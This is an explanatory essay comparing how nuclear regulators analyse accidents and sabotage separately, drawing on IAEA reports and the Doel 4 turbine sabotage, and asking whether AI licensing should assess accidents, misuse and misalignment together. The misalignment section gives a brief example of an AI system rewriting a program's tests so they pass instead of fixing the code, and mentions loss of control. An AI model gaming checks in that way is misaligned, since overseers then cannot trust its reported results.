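# Nuclear safety and nuclear security as separate analyses, and whether AI licensing should analyse accidents, misuse and misalignment together

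## How nuclear regulators and AI developers sort the causes of harm

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their consequences, while nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The two fields have different rules, methods and habits about secrecy, although at a power plant both mostly try to prevent a large release of radioactive material. People who study AI risks similarly distinguish accidents from misuse. They also have to account for misalignment, where the system itself pursues an aim nobody wanted, which cannot happen with a reactor. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm and for measures that prevent it. A government that required licences for advanced AI would have to decide whether one hazard analysis should cover accidents, misuse and misalignment,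 or whether each needs its own.

### Safety and security at a nuclear plant

The usual definitions of nuclear safety and nuclear security come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes standards and guidance for both fields. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), a report by the IAEA's advisory group of safety experts, quotes them. Safety means "proper operating conditions, prevention of accidents or mitigation of accident consequences", so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation hazards. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it.

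Safety and security staff differ in the events they worry about. Safety staff think about earthquakes, floods, fires, broken pipes and operators who follow the wrong procedure. Security staff think about people who want to steal or cause damage, and who act, in the group's words, "with the intention to circumvent protective measures". Unlike an earthquake, a saboteur might wait until a pump is out for repair.

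The boundary between safety and security is less clear than these definitions suggest. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary defines security in terms of "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", which no longer requires malice, and concedes that there is no exact distinction between the two terms. It describes safety as covering radiation's harm to people and the environment "whatever the cause". On that reading, a release caused by sabotage is also a safety matter, so part of security falls within safety.

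Nuclear safety and nuclear security developed separately because governments started them for different reasons. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), written jointly by the agency's safety and security advisory groups, traces this history. Security began with the fear that someone would steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium and build a bomb. The first international recommendations on physical protection came out in 1972, and a 1975 update still dealt only with theft and the recovery of stolen material. Governments treated reactor safety as a national matter until the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across borders in 1986. Four safety conventions followed, the first two within a year.

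Security law developed later. A convention on the physical protection of nuclear material entered into force in 1987, but trafficking in the 1990s exposed its weakness, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the IAEA's governing bodies to speed up work on security. In 2005 states adopted a stronger version of the convention and a new one on nuclear terrorism. The IAEA started a separate series of security guidance in 2006. Five committees and a commission work on its safety standards, while one committee works on its security guidance. A joint task force outlined a merger of the two series in 2009, but they had not merged by 2023.

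So the separation owes a good deal to the order in which governments became alarmed about safety and security, and its existence is only weak evidence that the two analyses should be separate. The advisory groups do, however, call a separate security culture "necessary and useful" for the period when security still had to become established.

### Loss of cooling, analysed twice

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, largely from radioactive decay, so it still needs cooling. The IAEA lists cooling as one of three fundamental safety functions, along with controlling the chain reaction and confining radioactive material. If water stops reaching the core, the fuel may be damaged and radioactive material may escape.

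Safety analysts approach this event with a probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how often combinations of failures lead to reactor damage or a release. That is the IAEA's term, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it a probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's 2016 background paper *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of a break in a pipe that brings cooling water to the core. Analysts call the break an initiating event and estimate how often a pipe of that size breaks. They then assume the pipe has broken and draw an event tree, in which each fork represents a system that the plant now needs and each branch represents that system working or failing. For each fork they draw a fault tree, which divides the system into pumps, valves and operators' actions and shows which combinations of failures disable it.

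A path through the event tree that ends in a damaged core is one accident sequence. Analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences for all initiating events, and the sum, as the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, is the core damage frequency. In symbols,

$$F=\sum_i f_i \sum_s P(s\mid i)$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of initiating event $i$ and $P(s\mid i)$ is the probability that the plant then follows damaging sequence $s$.

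Suppose, for illustration, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and there are two emergency pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 demands, so this sequence damages the core once in ten million years. Now suppose that a flood in a shared room also disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands. The sequence then damages the core roughly once in a million years, about eleven times as often, and the flood accounts for nearly all of that risk. This is why analysts pay particular attention to anything that can disable several components at once.

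Further stages of the assessment estimate how much radioactive material escapes and how it affects people and land. Uncertainty grows at each stage, since the last depends on factors such as the wind, and the NRC treats the results as a range of values instead of a single number. In addition to the frequency estimates, an operator must postulate a design basis accident and show, using conservative assumptions, that the plant would withstand it without unacceptable radiological effects.

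Security analysts also begin with an assumed event. The state defines a design basis threat, an attacker whom the plant must be able to defeat, by features such as numbers, weapons, explosives, information and help from insiders. The operator can expect national forces to help against anything stronger. The threat has been part of US regulations since 1979, and the NRC requires plants to defend against it "with high assurance". The public text of the rule in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, includes stealth, diversions, and attacks by one group through one entrance or by several groups and individuals through several entrances. The attackers are well trained, know enough to recognise specific equipment and, in FindLaw's copy of the rule, are "willing to kill or be killed". According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, a company seeking an operating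 licence must show the regulator that its plant design and staff can withstand such attackers.

For the same pipe and two pumps, security analysts assume an attack rather than estimate how often saboteurs arrive. Safety experts tell them which combinations of equipment would have to stop working before cooling fails (US rules call such a combination a target set). The operator places that equipment inside vital areas, behind an extra layer of detection, access control and delay, and the analysts assess whether the defenders can stop the assumed attackers before they reach enough of it to make cooling fail. The figure of once in a million years does not help here, because attackers would disable both pumps deliberately. The second pump still has value, but now because the attackers have to reach it as well.

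The IAEA glossary's entry on risk explains that the frequency is missing because likelihoods in security "usually depend on human decisions and actions rather than random processes", so analysts can seldom put numbers on them. Regulators still judge likelihood when they choose the design basis threat, the attacker a plant must be prepared to resist. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the US design basis threat of the 1990s was a team of three with one insider, who supplied information but took no part in the assault. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. Nearly 20 suicidal attackers took part in the plot of 11 September 2001, so a plant could have fully met its design basis threat the day before and still have been unprepared for an attack of that kind.

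The threat is also partly a judgement about how to divide responsibility for defence between a company and the state. When its commissioners voted on a revision of the rule after 2001, the NRC described the threat as the attacker characteristics that private guards should reasonably have to face. No estimate of how often attacks occur could settle that judgement.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment in AI

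The words "safety" and "security" are less settled in AI. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing them by intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attacks. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't protect against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. To guard against this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

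Three causes of harm need telling apart.

An accident is harm that neither a person nor an AI system was aiming at. For example, a language model gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a user relies on it.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. An attacker words a request so that the model ignores its filters and writes malicious code. (Lin and colleagues use "misuse" for the medical case as well; the narrower sense, with intent, is the useful one here.)

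Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not want. For example, a system told to repair a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead. If a misaligned system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it, the result is loss of control.

Misuse of AI is closer to theft of nuclear material than to sabotage, because the damage happens later and in another place, although the user of an AI service does not need to steal anything. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against attacks on the AI system itself, such as theft of the model or poisoning of its training data. But a person who gets malicious code out of a model may leave the model intact and harm someone else.

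Misalignment is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, which follows from their rule because no person intends harm. But that rule combines the question of whether a hostile person is behind the event with the question of whether the source of the harm can take the defences into account and work around them. In a nuclear plant, the two questions nearly always have the same answer, which is no for pumps and floods and yes for saboteurs. The system that rewrites its tests has no hostile person behind it, yet it works around the defences as the forger of the checksum does. An analyst who treats it like a faulty pump may give it a failure rate that means little, while one who treats it like a saboteur will look for a motive, an outside group and a point of entry, and may find none of them.

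The broader usage of "safety" avoids the problem of sorting causes by putting them all in one category. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under AI safety, as Lin and colleagues point out, and the IAEA's glossary similarly allows "safety" to cover radiation harm from any cause. But even with a shared term, someone still has to decide whether to estimate how often harm will occur or to assume an adversary is trying to cause it.

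### What a licence requires, and what "safeguards" means

Licensing prohibits an activity until a regulator has approved evidence about its hazards. In the nuclear field, this evidence includes what the IAEA calls a safety case, a collection of arguments and evidence that a facility or activity is safe. For lower risks, the agency recognises a lighter form, registration, which also involves a safety assessment but requires less of the applicant. It suits activities that vary little, need simple procedures and have a record of few problems. An AI licence would require a developer to submit evidence before a step such as training or release, and to wait for an answer. Whether existing AI laws amount to licensing therefore depends on whether they require approval or only notice.

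The word "safeguards" means different things in nuclear regulation and AI development. The IAEA uses it for checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI developers commonly use it for measures that stop people from using a model for harm, though "misuse protections" is a clearer name for these. US nuclear rules use the word in a third sense. The NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists guidance that the public cannot read because it contains "safeguards information", meaning information about plant security.

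### Five parts that regulators could join one at a time

Regulators can keep two analyses separate, coordinate them by having staff check each against the other, or unify them in one analysis that covers all causes. A regime has at least five parts, and a government could join any of them while leaving the others separate.

| Part of the regime | What it settles | The question for an AI licence |
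|---|---|---|
| Criterion for unacceptable harm | How much harm the regulator refuses to accept | Does the same damage count equally whether or not somebody intended it? |
| List of scenarios | Which routes to that harm an applicant must analyse | Do false advice, deliberate attacks and unwanted aims belong on one list? |
| Treatment of likelihood | Whether analysts estimate how often an event occurs or assume that it does | For which causes does a meaningful frequency exist? |
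| Choice of measures and review of changes | Which protections the applicant installs, and who checks later alterations | Does anyone check a new misuse protection for its effect on accidents and misalignment? |
| Institution and its rules on information | Who judges the evidence and who may read it | Can one regulator publish some findings and withhold others? |

In the United States, a single regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), handles both safety and security but still analyses them separately. It uses frequencies to analyse accidents and an assumed attacker to analyse sabotage.

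The criterion for harm looks like the easiest part for nuclear safety and security to share. The IAEA's safety group wrote in 2010 that the acceptable risk is "presumptively the same" for a safety event and a security event, but a shared criterion for risk is harder to reach because risk combines harm with likelihood. Regulators can already apply one limit on the size of a release to both fields, but they can't do the same with a limit on core damage frequency, because security analysts have no frequency to compare with it.

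Safety and security scenario lists already overlap, as the pipe and the pumps show. The 2023 advisory groups wrote that, for complex systems, only safety experts can identify the vulnerable equipment before design begins. But the overlap is limited, because someone who steals plutonium need not damage the reactor, and a list that starts from core damage would leave that scenario out. On likelihood, the same groups saw parts of probabilistic assessment becoming useful in security and wanted more work on an integrated method.

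Safety and security teams can choose protective measures together even if they analyse risks separately. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a containment building, which holds radioactive material in and keeps attackers out. Others can conflict, as when a barrier that delays attackers also delays the fire brigade. Even teams with quite different methods can catch such conflicts if each reviews what the other proposes to build or alter.

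Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each had one regulator for both safety and security when the advisory groups wrote in 2023, while Australia and France had two. Under either arrangement, the two fields have conflicting rules on information. Safety staff share reports of failures widely so that other plants can avoid them, while security staff tell only those who need to know. The conflict extends to the probabilistic safety assessment, which shows operators which combination of failures would damage the core and could show an attacker the same thing. The IAEA's safety group advised withholding such details.

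## The IAEA's advice on conflicts between safety and security

Before 2010 the IAEA's safety group had written about plant security only in passing. INSAG-24 was its first study of the interface between safety and security, where measures taken for one can help or harm the other. Members of the agency's security advisory group helped to prepare the report, though their group did not necessarily endorse it. Security guidance was still sparse compared with safety guidance, and the safety group wanted security rules to develop without undermining safety. INSAG-24 covered only power plants, where sabotage is the main concern. Theft matters less there, except at plants that use fresh fuel containing plutonium.

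### Measures that help both fields, and measures that conflict

Designing a plant to survive accidents also makes it harder to attack. Safety systems must meet a single failure criterion, which requires them to work even after one set of their equipment fails. Designers meet it with spare equipment or equipment of different types, so an attacker has to disable several targets instead of one. How much this helps depends on the layout. Two pumps side by side in the same room can meet the criterion, but a single explosive or a flood could disable both. Putting them in separate rooms helps against either. In 2023, the IAEA's safety and security groups jointly listed spatial separation among the measures that matter for both fields.

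Access control keeps unqualified workers away from important equipment and high radiation, and it also keeps out intruders and weapons. In an evacuation, the entry records show whether everybody has left. The IAEA's safety group warned that high radiation alone may not deter attackers who are prepared to die. According to the group, equipment that tolerates an operator's mistake also gives some protection against an employee who does the wrong thing on purpose.

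Other measures help one field at the expense of the other. The group's examples concern quite ordinary features of a plant.

| Measure | What it is for | What it costs the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers that delay attackers | Police have time to arrive | Firefighters get in late and staff get out late |
| Closing areas during an attack | Attackers cannot use them | Operators may be unable to reach equipment they need |
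| Firing positions for guards | Guards can stop an assault | Shots may hit safety equipment or cut off the way to it |
| Heavy bunkers around equipment | The equipment survives an assault | Staff have more trouble inspecting and maintaining it |
| Quick ways in and out | Responders arrive and workers escape in time | Attackers gain a way in |
| Switching off power to an area for maintenance | Staff can do the work | Surveillance systems may stop as well |

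The group thought that safety and security specialists could settle many of these conflicts by working out specific solutions together. For instance, a door that opens freely only from the inside lets staff escape and still delays attackers, although an insider could open it for them. Such solutions cost least while the plant is still being designed, and the group wanted both kinds of specialist involved from the start. It also wanted operators to have every proposed change to design, layout or procedure checked for its effect on both safety and security.

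Later changes to a nuclear facility can weaken security because the people who make them are usually thinking about something else. In the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), experts from national regulators give the example of a new electric conduit that leaves a gap in a physical barrier. An attacker could also use construction machines on site. Such weaknesses may last only a few days, but an attacker can wait for them, so the experts want security staff to assess the site during the work as well as after it. To prevent oversights, they suggest a checklist for engineering changes that explicitly mentions security.

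None of this requires a shared method of analysis. A security officer can see that the conduit goes through the fence without knowing how often pipes break. But some conflicts remain after everyone has looked at the drawings. For those, the safety group advised in 2010 that the overall risk to the public should be minimised, which is much more demanding than checking drawings.

### One acceptable risk without a frequency for attacks

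Minimising overall risk requires weighing the risk from accidents against the risk from attacks. The IAEA's safety group makes two other claims that are relevant to whether this can be done. It says that the acceptable risk is presumptively the same for both, and that analysts usually identify security risks by deterministic methods (expert judgement and operating experience) because probabilistic methods are difficult to apply to security.

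The difficulty shows as soon as one writes the risk down. The yearly risk from attacks on a plant is

$$R=\lambda\,p\,C$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of attacks to expect in a year, $p$ is the probability that an attack succeeds and $C$ is the harm if it does. With a design basis threat, security analysts can study $p$ and $C$ for the assumed attacker. They have no value for $\lambda$, so they cannot show that $R$ is below any limit, let alone the limit for accidents.

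Suppose a regulator accepts severe reactor damage once in a million years at each plant, and the guards would defeat the assumed attackers 19 times out of 20 (both numbers are invented). A plant then meets the limit only if such an attack happens no more than once in 50,000 years. For a country with 100 plants, that is one attack somewhere every 500 years. Nothing in the security analysis would help the regulator decide whether that rate is a reasonable assumption.

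The group's first claim therefore does not fit its second if the first is meant as a rule for regulators to apply. The first claim is easier to defend as a statement of values. Radiation does the same damage to a person's body whoever released it, and it would be strange to tolerate more of it because somebody released it deliberately. The word "presumptively" also allows exceptions. For instance, a government might decide to be stricter about attacks because they spread fear, which the group's chairman mentioned in his foreword.

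Regulators can also check a version of the claim stated as a limit on consequences, which requires only $C$. The IAEA's 2024 report suggests that a state could set the same threshold for unacceptable radiological consequences for accidents and for malicious acts. The agency's security guidance allows this but does not require it, and the report says that a state which keeps different thresholds should fully explore its reasons.

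Even so, a limit on consequences will not settle the dispute about the barrier and the fire brigade. Suppose that the barrier cuts the probability of a successful attack from 20% to 10%, but delays firefighters enough to add one case of severe damage in a million years. If the harm is the same either way, the barrier reduces overall risk only when

$$\lambda\times 0.10>10^{-6}$$

that is, when attacks come more often than once in 100,000 years. No intelligence agency could confirm or refute that figure. The calculation is still useful, because it tells the safety and security staff what they would have to believe in order to want the barrier, and in many cases the answer may be so lopsided that they agree. The 2024 experts saw some benefit in a common risk metric for exactly these conflicts. They did not set one out, and referred readers to a separate IAEA publication on security assessment.

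The contrast between probabilistic safety and deterministic security is also only partial, because safety analysts use deterministic methods too. The design basis accident is an assumed event, much like the design basis threat. The main difference is that, according to the IAEA's joint groups, the operator derives the accident and the regulator reviews it, whereas the state sets the threat. Designers must also consider some accidents worse than the design basis accident. For these they may use best estimates instead of conservative assumptions, but they must still keep releases within set limits. An attack can lead to either sort of accident, or to something more severe than both.

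This lets regulators join the two analyses. The IAEA's 2024 experts wrote that where security measures do not look effective enough to prevent a malicious act, safety analysts may need to add that act to the safety case as another initiating event. They then work out how the plant responds, as they would for a pipe break. The core heats up equally fast whether a worn bearing or a bomb stopped the pump, but a bomb may also have damaged other equipment the analysts were relying on.

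Using accident scenarios to find attacks takes more care. Safety analysts leave out some accidents because they are extremely improbable, and the same experts advised reconsidering these when looking for ways to sabotage a plant. For example, a safety analyst might drop a scenario in which two valves in different buildings open by mistake at the same moment, because that would happen only once in a billion years. Two people with keys and a telephone could open both valves deliberately, but a security team that starts from the finished safety case would never see the scenario. If a regulator wants one list of scenarios for both fields, the analysts have to draw it up before they remove any for being improbable.

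### Openness in safety and secrecy in security

Safety staff have good reasons to be open, and security staff have good reasons to be secretive. If a plant describes a gap in its fence, someone may try to use it, and the IAEA's safety group added that news of malicious acts can encourage similar ones. The group allowed exceptions to both openness and secrecy, because the public needs some general information about security, and an ordinary equipment failure sometimes reveals a weakness that an attacker could use.

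A regulator therefore cannot judge whether a document is sensitive by which department produced it. The IAEA's 2024 report gives a better test, which is whether the information would be useful to someone with malicious intent. Much safety information is sensitive by that test, including detailed accident analyses and the exact location of equipment. Operators often publish all but a small part of a safety assessment, while the security assessment goes to only a few people at the company and the regulator. The report also warns against officials invoking security to withhold harmless information of public interest.

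Too much secrecy weakens security itself. The IAEA's joint groups judged in 2023 that people in nuclear security share too little information, which makes their work less effective because others do not understand the threat or the principles for meeting it. Staff other than guards can also notice intruders. A technician who knows roughly what an attack might look like can report an odd request for a floor plan, which an uninformed technician would probably answer. But the same briefing also reaches any insider who plans to help the attackers. The 2024 experts had no formula for how much to tell staff and recommended that safety and security people decide together.

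Emergencies make the problem urgent, partly because an operator may not know at first whether an accident or an attack has begun. Neighbouring countries need to know about radiation whatever its cause, but not how many attackers there are or how the police intend to stop them. The 2024 experts noted that some of these details need protection only until the attack is over. The IAEA's standard form for reporting emergencies has an encrypted section for such material, which only authorised staff in member states can read. Officials can therefore share some facts about an event widely and restrict others, provided they have agreed beforehand which facts to restrict.

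If a single document covered accidents and attacks, these rules could restrict all of it because of its most sensitive page, and outside engineers might lose access to accident findings that they now use and criticise. Much of this loss is avoidable if the analyses stay separate and some staff work with both. A safety engineer with a security clearance can read both analyses and tell each team what it needs to change, while the accident analysis stays public apart from the parts that would help an attacker.

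### Whether to merge cultures, terms and standards

In 2023 the IAEA's safety and security groups recommended going beyond good coordination. They called for more work on an integrated method of assessment, a single glossary, and an integrated culture in place of separate safety and security cultures. "Culture" here means the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people take safety or security. The groups also thought that a common process for writing standards would probably be more effective and use fewer resources than two processes.

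The groups base their case mainly on the common purpose of safety and security and on the way companies work. A plant has one management, which wants the same questioning attitude and prompt reporting of problems from everybody. The groups also pointed to an imbalance at the IAEA. Its Board of Governors approves all safety requirements, but a deputy director general approves nearly all the security guidance, and more effort goes into writing the safety standards although both series are of equal value.

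Elsewhere in the same report, the groups took a much weaker position than in their formal recommendation. They proposed closer coordination between the two cultures and did not exclude a joint culture as a long-term goal. They also did not think that merging the top documents of the two series would be simple. The safety document sets out principles, whereas the security document lists the elements that a state's security regime must contain, including penalties for certain criminal acts. A merged set of principles would still need that list beside it.

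A year later, experts writing for the IAEA said that safety culture and security culture "need not be merged" and, on the next page, that they "cannot be merged". Only the first statement is compatible with the 2023 recommendation. Their reason was that security deals with deliberate acts and therefore requires different attitudes and behaviour.

If a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position, safety managers want her to report it, so they promise not to punish honest mistakes. Security managers have to ask whether it was a mistake, since a malicious insider would also say so. If she expects an investigation, she may keep quiet. The 2024 experts described this difference as superficial because both fields must find a balance between complacency and understanding. That seems to dismiss the difference too quickly. A plant can adopt both attitudes, but even with common values it still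 has to decide who sees her report first and what she may lose by making it.

The proposal for one glossary has a milder version of the same problem. Both fields use the phrase "defence in depth" for several layers of protection. In safety, a later layer makes up for the failure of an earlier one, while in security the layers also have to detect intruders and delay them until guards arrive. The 2024 experts warned that specialists who share the phrase may misunderstand each other's methods, or feel a false sense of security because they think they agree. A common glossary would help if it printed both meanings side by side, but imposing one definition on both fields might hide the difference from the specialists who most need to know about it.

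Neither document commits governments to anything. The 2023 recommendations were the opinions of two advisory groups, and the 2024 guidance is expert opinion, not a consensus of member states. The 2024 guidance also shows that little of the merger had happened by March 2024. For almost every topic, from licensing to emergency planning, it lists the IAEA's "safety requirements and guidance" separately from its "security recommendations and guidance". The headings differ because the agency sets requirements for safety but makes recommendations for security.

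The 2024 experts offered regulators a working rule, "the same wherever possible, different wherever necessary", rather than recommending a merger. They feared that harmonised rules would become too general and dilute the expertise each field needs. They said regulators have moved back and forth between harmonisation and specialisation in search of the right balance. This history counts against treating full unification as the natural end point, but it does not show that any particular country has found the right balance.

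### One regulator or two

In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees both safety and security, but it has a separate set of assessment principles for each. In France, according to the IAEA's joint groups, a second authority oversees security and the control of nuclear material. If a security fence would obstruct an escape route, an applicant in the United Kingdom can take the conflict to a single regulator, whereas in France two authorities have to reach compatible answers.

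The safety group said in 2010 that many countries saw advantages in a single regulator, and that countries with two needed a formal way for them to consult each other. In the IAEA's 2024 report, experts were less sure that the number of regulators matters much. A single regulator with separate departments also needs a coordination procedure, and it may favour its leaders' own field when allocating money and staff. Separate bodies find conflicts harder to handle, but the experts saw some value in these conflicts, which can expose a basic problem that a single office might have played down.

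Canada has gone further than most countries in combining safety and security. One law covers both, along with the checks against diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and one commission applies it. The commission divides its oversight into 14 areas, with safety analysis and security as separate areas, and staff assess all 14 when a company applies for a licence or a renewal. No facility may operate unless it is both safe and secure. The commission's rules also use the term "safety culture" to include security culture, except where they distinguish between the two. Canada thus makes one licensing decision based on separate assessments.

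In Hungary, government decrees at the end of 2015 brought nuclear safety and security under the Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority, but a nuclear power plant still needs an operating licence and a separate physical protection licence. The same department handles both applications and brings in specialists from other departments, and the authority issues a licence only when all the sections concerned agree. The national police also take part in physical protection licensing because they can judge whether the response forces are adequate.

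Hungarian law also gives safety priority over any other consideration, which might settle some conflicts in advance. If security counts as one of those considerations, this rule differs from the advice to minimise overall risk, because it would favour an escape route over a barrier even when the barrier prevented more harm. If "safety" in the law includes protection from sabotage, as it does in the broadest IAEA usage, the rule does not help decide between the two.

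Other countries have changed their rules without changing their institutions. Romania has a separate regulation that brings together all parts of the safety–security interface and gives operators more detail about how to manage it. The United States also has a rule on the interface. Sweden's regulator has worked towards joint regulations for both fields to simplify oversight. Officials in Brazil keep a list of items that matter to both safety and security, such as an emergency door that helps to contain radioactive material and could also affect security. None of these forms of coordination requires an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

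Joint exercises are the usual way to test whether such arrangements work. An exercise may begin with attackers entering the plant and end with operators trying to prevent a release. The guards normally have to lose, or the operators would have nothing to do. The 2024 experts pointed out that the security part of the exercise may then fall short of what the regulator expects, even though the guards lost only because the script required it. Organisers who want to test both teams properly have to score them separately.

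## Sabotage at the Doel 4 reactor and what accident analysis could do with it

Exercises that begin with attackers entering a plant do not prepare anyone for an attacker who already works there. In August 2014, such an attacker probably wrecked the turbine of Doel 4, a reactor in northern Belgium. The damage looked at first like a technical fault, so this is a good case for examining how far accident analysis can help against sabotage.

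### How a loss of oil became a criminal case

Doel 4 is a pressurised water reactor of 1,039 megawatts, owned and run by Electrabel. Heat from the reactor makes steam, which turns a turbine that drives the generator. On 5 August 2014, some 65,000 litres of the turbine's lubricating oil drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The plant shut down automatically, but too late to protect the turbine. The Belgian public broadcaster BRF reported ten years later that the turbine had run dry and its shaft had seized.

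Early reports were muddled. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) first said that staff had shut the plant down by hand after noticing the oil level falling. A correction the next day said that the shutdown had been automatic, that the valve through which the oil escaped was undamaged, and that the public prosecutor was involved.

The valve was undamaged, which ruled out a simple accident in which a part breaks. Somebody must have opened it. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* explains that the valve allowed staff to drain the oil quickly into an emergency tank in case of fire, and that nobody had given an order to open it. BRF reported that whoever opened it had also turned round its sign so that it still read "closed", which made it hard to believe that a worker had opened the wrong valve by mistake. Belgium's regulator,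 the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), sent a team to the site. Lynch (2014), in *Sabotage Shuts Belgian Nuclear Plant*, quotes its finding that the leak was "probably caused by a deliberate manual action".

The saboteur had therefore used a fire precaution that worked as designed. PBS's *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security*, drawing on research at Harvard, describes the valve as already locked, but a lock is a weak defence against someone whose job may give him the key. A further lock would make such a valve harder to misuse but also slower to open in a fire.

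Electrabel at first expected the outage to last until mid-September. The main damage was in the turbine's high-pressure section, and the reactor restarted only on 19 December, four and a half months after the shutdown. AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) put the cost of the repair in Germany at €30 million. The lost electricity cost more. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the company could lose €40 million a month, which would come to €180 million over the whole outage. BRF later reported a lower total of just under €140 million for the repair and outage together.

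Prosecutors in East Flanders passed the case to the federal prosecutor's office once terrorism seemed possible. Later that year André Vandoren, a Belgian official, told VRT NWS that investigators were concentrating on terrorism and that he thought somebody had spent a long time preparing the act. Investigators also considered whether an employee with a grudge against management was responsible. Nobody claimed responsibility.

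The investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. That left too many suspects. There were no cameras near the valve, and the badge system did not limit each worker closely enough to the areas his job required. One witness described an unknown man in dark clothing and glasses, whom the police never traced. After seven years the investigating magistrate ended the inquiry without charging anyone and left the federal prosecutor to decide whether the case against certain people was strong enough to send them to court. According to BRF, the authorities closed the file in 2022, and the case remains unsolved.

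The suspicion of terrorism had some basis. Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* reports that an employee with clearance for the plant's vital areas had left almost two years earlier to become a foreign fighter. BRF adds that a colleague went to Syria with him, and that the plant dismissed several workers on security grounds in the months after the sabotage. None of this connects anybody to the valve, as BRF points out, but it shows that vetting had cleared at least one person the plant would not have wanted near its vital equipment.

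FANC required stricter security at all Belgian nuclear plants. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* lists many more cameras, a modified badge system, extra checks on how backup circuits are configured, and a "four eyes" rule, which lets staff enter certain areas only in pairs. Electrabel's *Doel 4* also mentions additional locks on major installations and more training in security culture. An IAEA team happened to review Belgium's physical protection in November 2014, while the reactor was still out of service. According to the Belgian government's account in the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report*, the team found the national regime robust, with room for improvement.

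### Whether the turbine was vital equipment

The turbine was almost certainly not among the equipment protected as vital, though this is an inference, because plants keep their lists of vital areas confidential. The IAEA's advisory groups count equipment as vital if its sabotage could lead, directly or indirectly, to unacceptable radiological consequences. FANC said the turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and that the incident had no effect on the safety of staff, the public or the environment. It rated the incident at level 1, the lowest of seven levels on the international scale for nuclear events.

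If it is right, a correct security analysis could have left the turbine with ordinary protection, because such an analysis aims to prevent a release of radioactive material and the sabotage caused none. Belgium still lost a large power station for months, at a time when, according to VRT NWS, the country had a major problem generating electricity. A government that also wanted to prevent that kind of harm would need a longer list of equipment to protect, based on what could interrupt the electricity supply as well as what could cause a release.

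The turbine still matters to reactor safety. When it stops unexpectedly, the plant has to shut down the reactor and keep removing its heat, so safety analysts treat the event as an initiating event, like the broken pipe in the earlier example. At Doel, the shutdown revealed that a technical defect had made one of three pumps unavailable in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply stops. The reactor reached a safe standstill without further trouble, but the sequence of events had included both a deliberate act and an ordinary breakdown.

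An event tree can represent that sequence, but the usual failure rates for the pumps apply only if the saboteur left them alone. That was not a safe assumption at Doel, where investigators had evidence of glue in locks and of pumps being shut down. Alex Polfliet, who wrote a book on the case, said there had been two attempts to sabotage pumps in the steam circuit in the weeks before.

### From a fault tree to target sets

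For a saboteur who does interfere with the pumps, analysts can still use the structure of the fault tree. Imagine two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, drawing water from the same tank. Let $A$ and $B$ stand for the failure of each pump and $W$ for the loss of the water. The first pump delivers nothing if $A$ or $W$ happens, the second if $B$ or $W$ happens, and cooling fails if neither delivers. With a plus sign for "or" and multiplication for "and", the loss of cooling is

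$$T=(A+W)(B+W)=AB+W$$

Multiplying out the brackets also gives $AW$ and $BW$, but these drop out because losing the water is enough on its own to cause the failure. The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets, the combinations that cause the failure and contain nothing unnecessary. There are two here, the pair of pumps ($AB$) and the tank alone ($W$).

Safety analysts next attach a probability to each combination and concentrate on the most likely ones. Security analysts can take the same list without the probabilities and treat each combination as a candidate target set. The NRC's *Security Assessment Requirements for New Nuclear Power Reactor Designs*, a rule proposed in 2006, defines target sets to include operator actions as well as equipment. Attackers might therefore complete a target set by keeping an operator away from a valve he needs to close. The definition also excludes rescue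 by operators' "extraordinary action", so a plant cannot shorten its list by relying on such action. A fault tree for the reactor core would miss a separate case, the draining of the spent fuel pool.

Defenders need to keep only one item in each target set working, which in this example means the tank and either pump. But if they defend only the first pump, they depend on it to start when needed, so its ordinary failure rate matters for security again. When that pump is out for repair, they have to defend the other one.

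An attacker has to reach the equipment listed in the fault tree, so the analysts replace each item with the room that contains it. If both pumps are in one room, $AB$ reduces to that room. Analysts who study fires and floods make a similar substitution. For insiders, it would make sense to then replace each room with the jobs that give access to it. This might reveal that one maintenance worker has access to two pumps at opposite ends of a plant.

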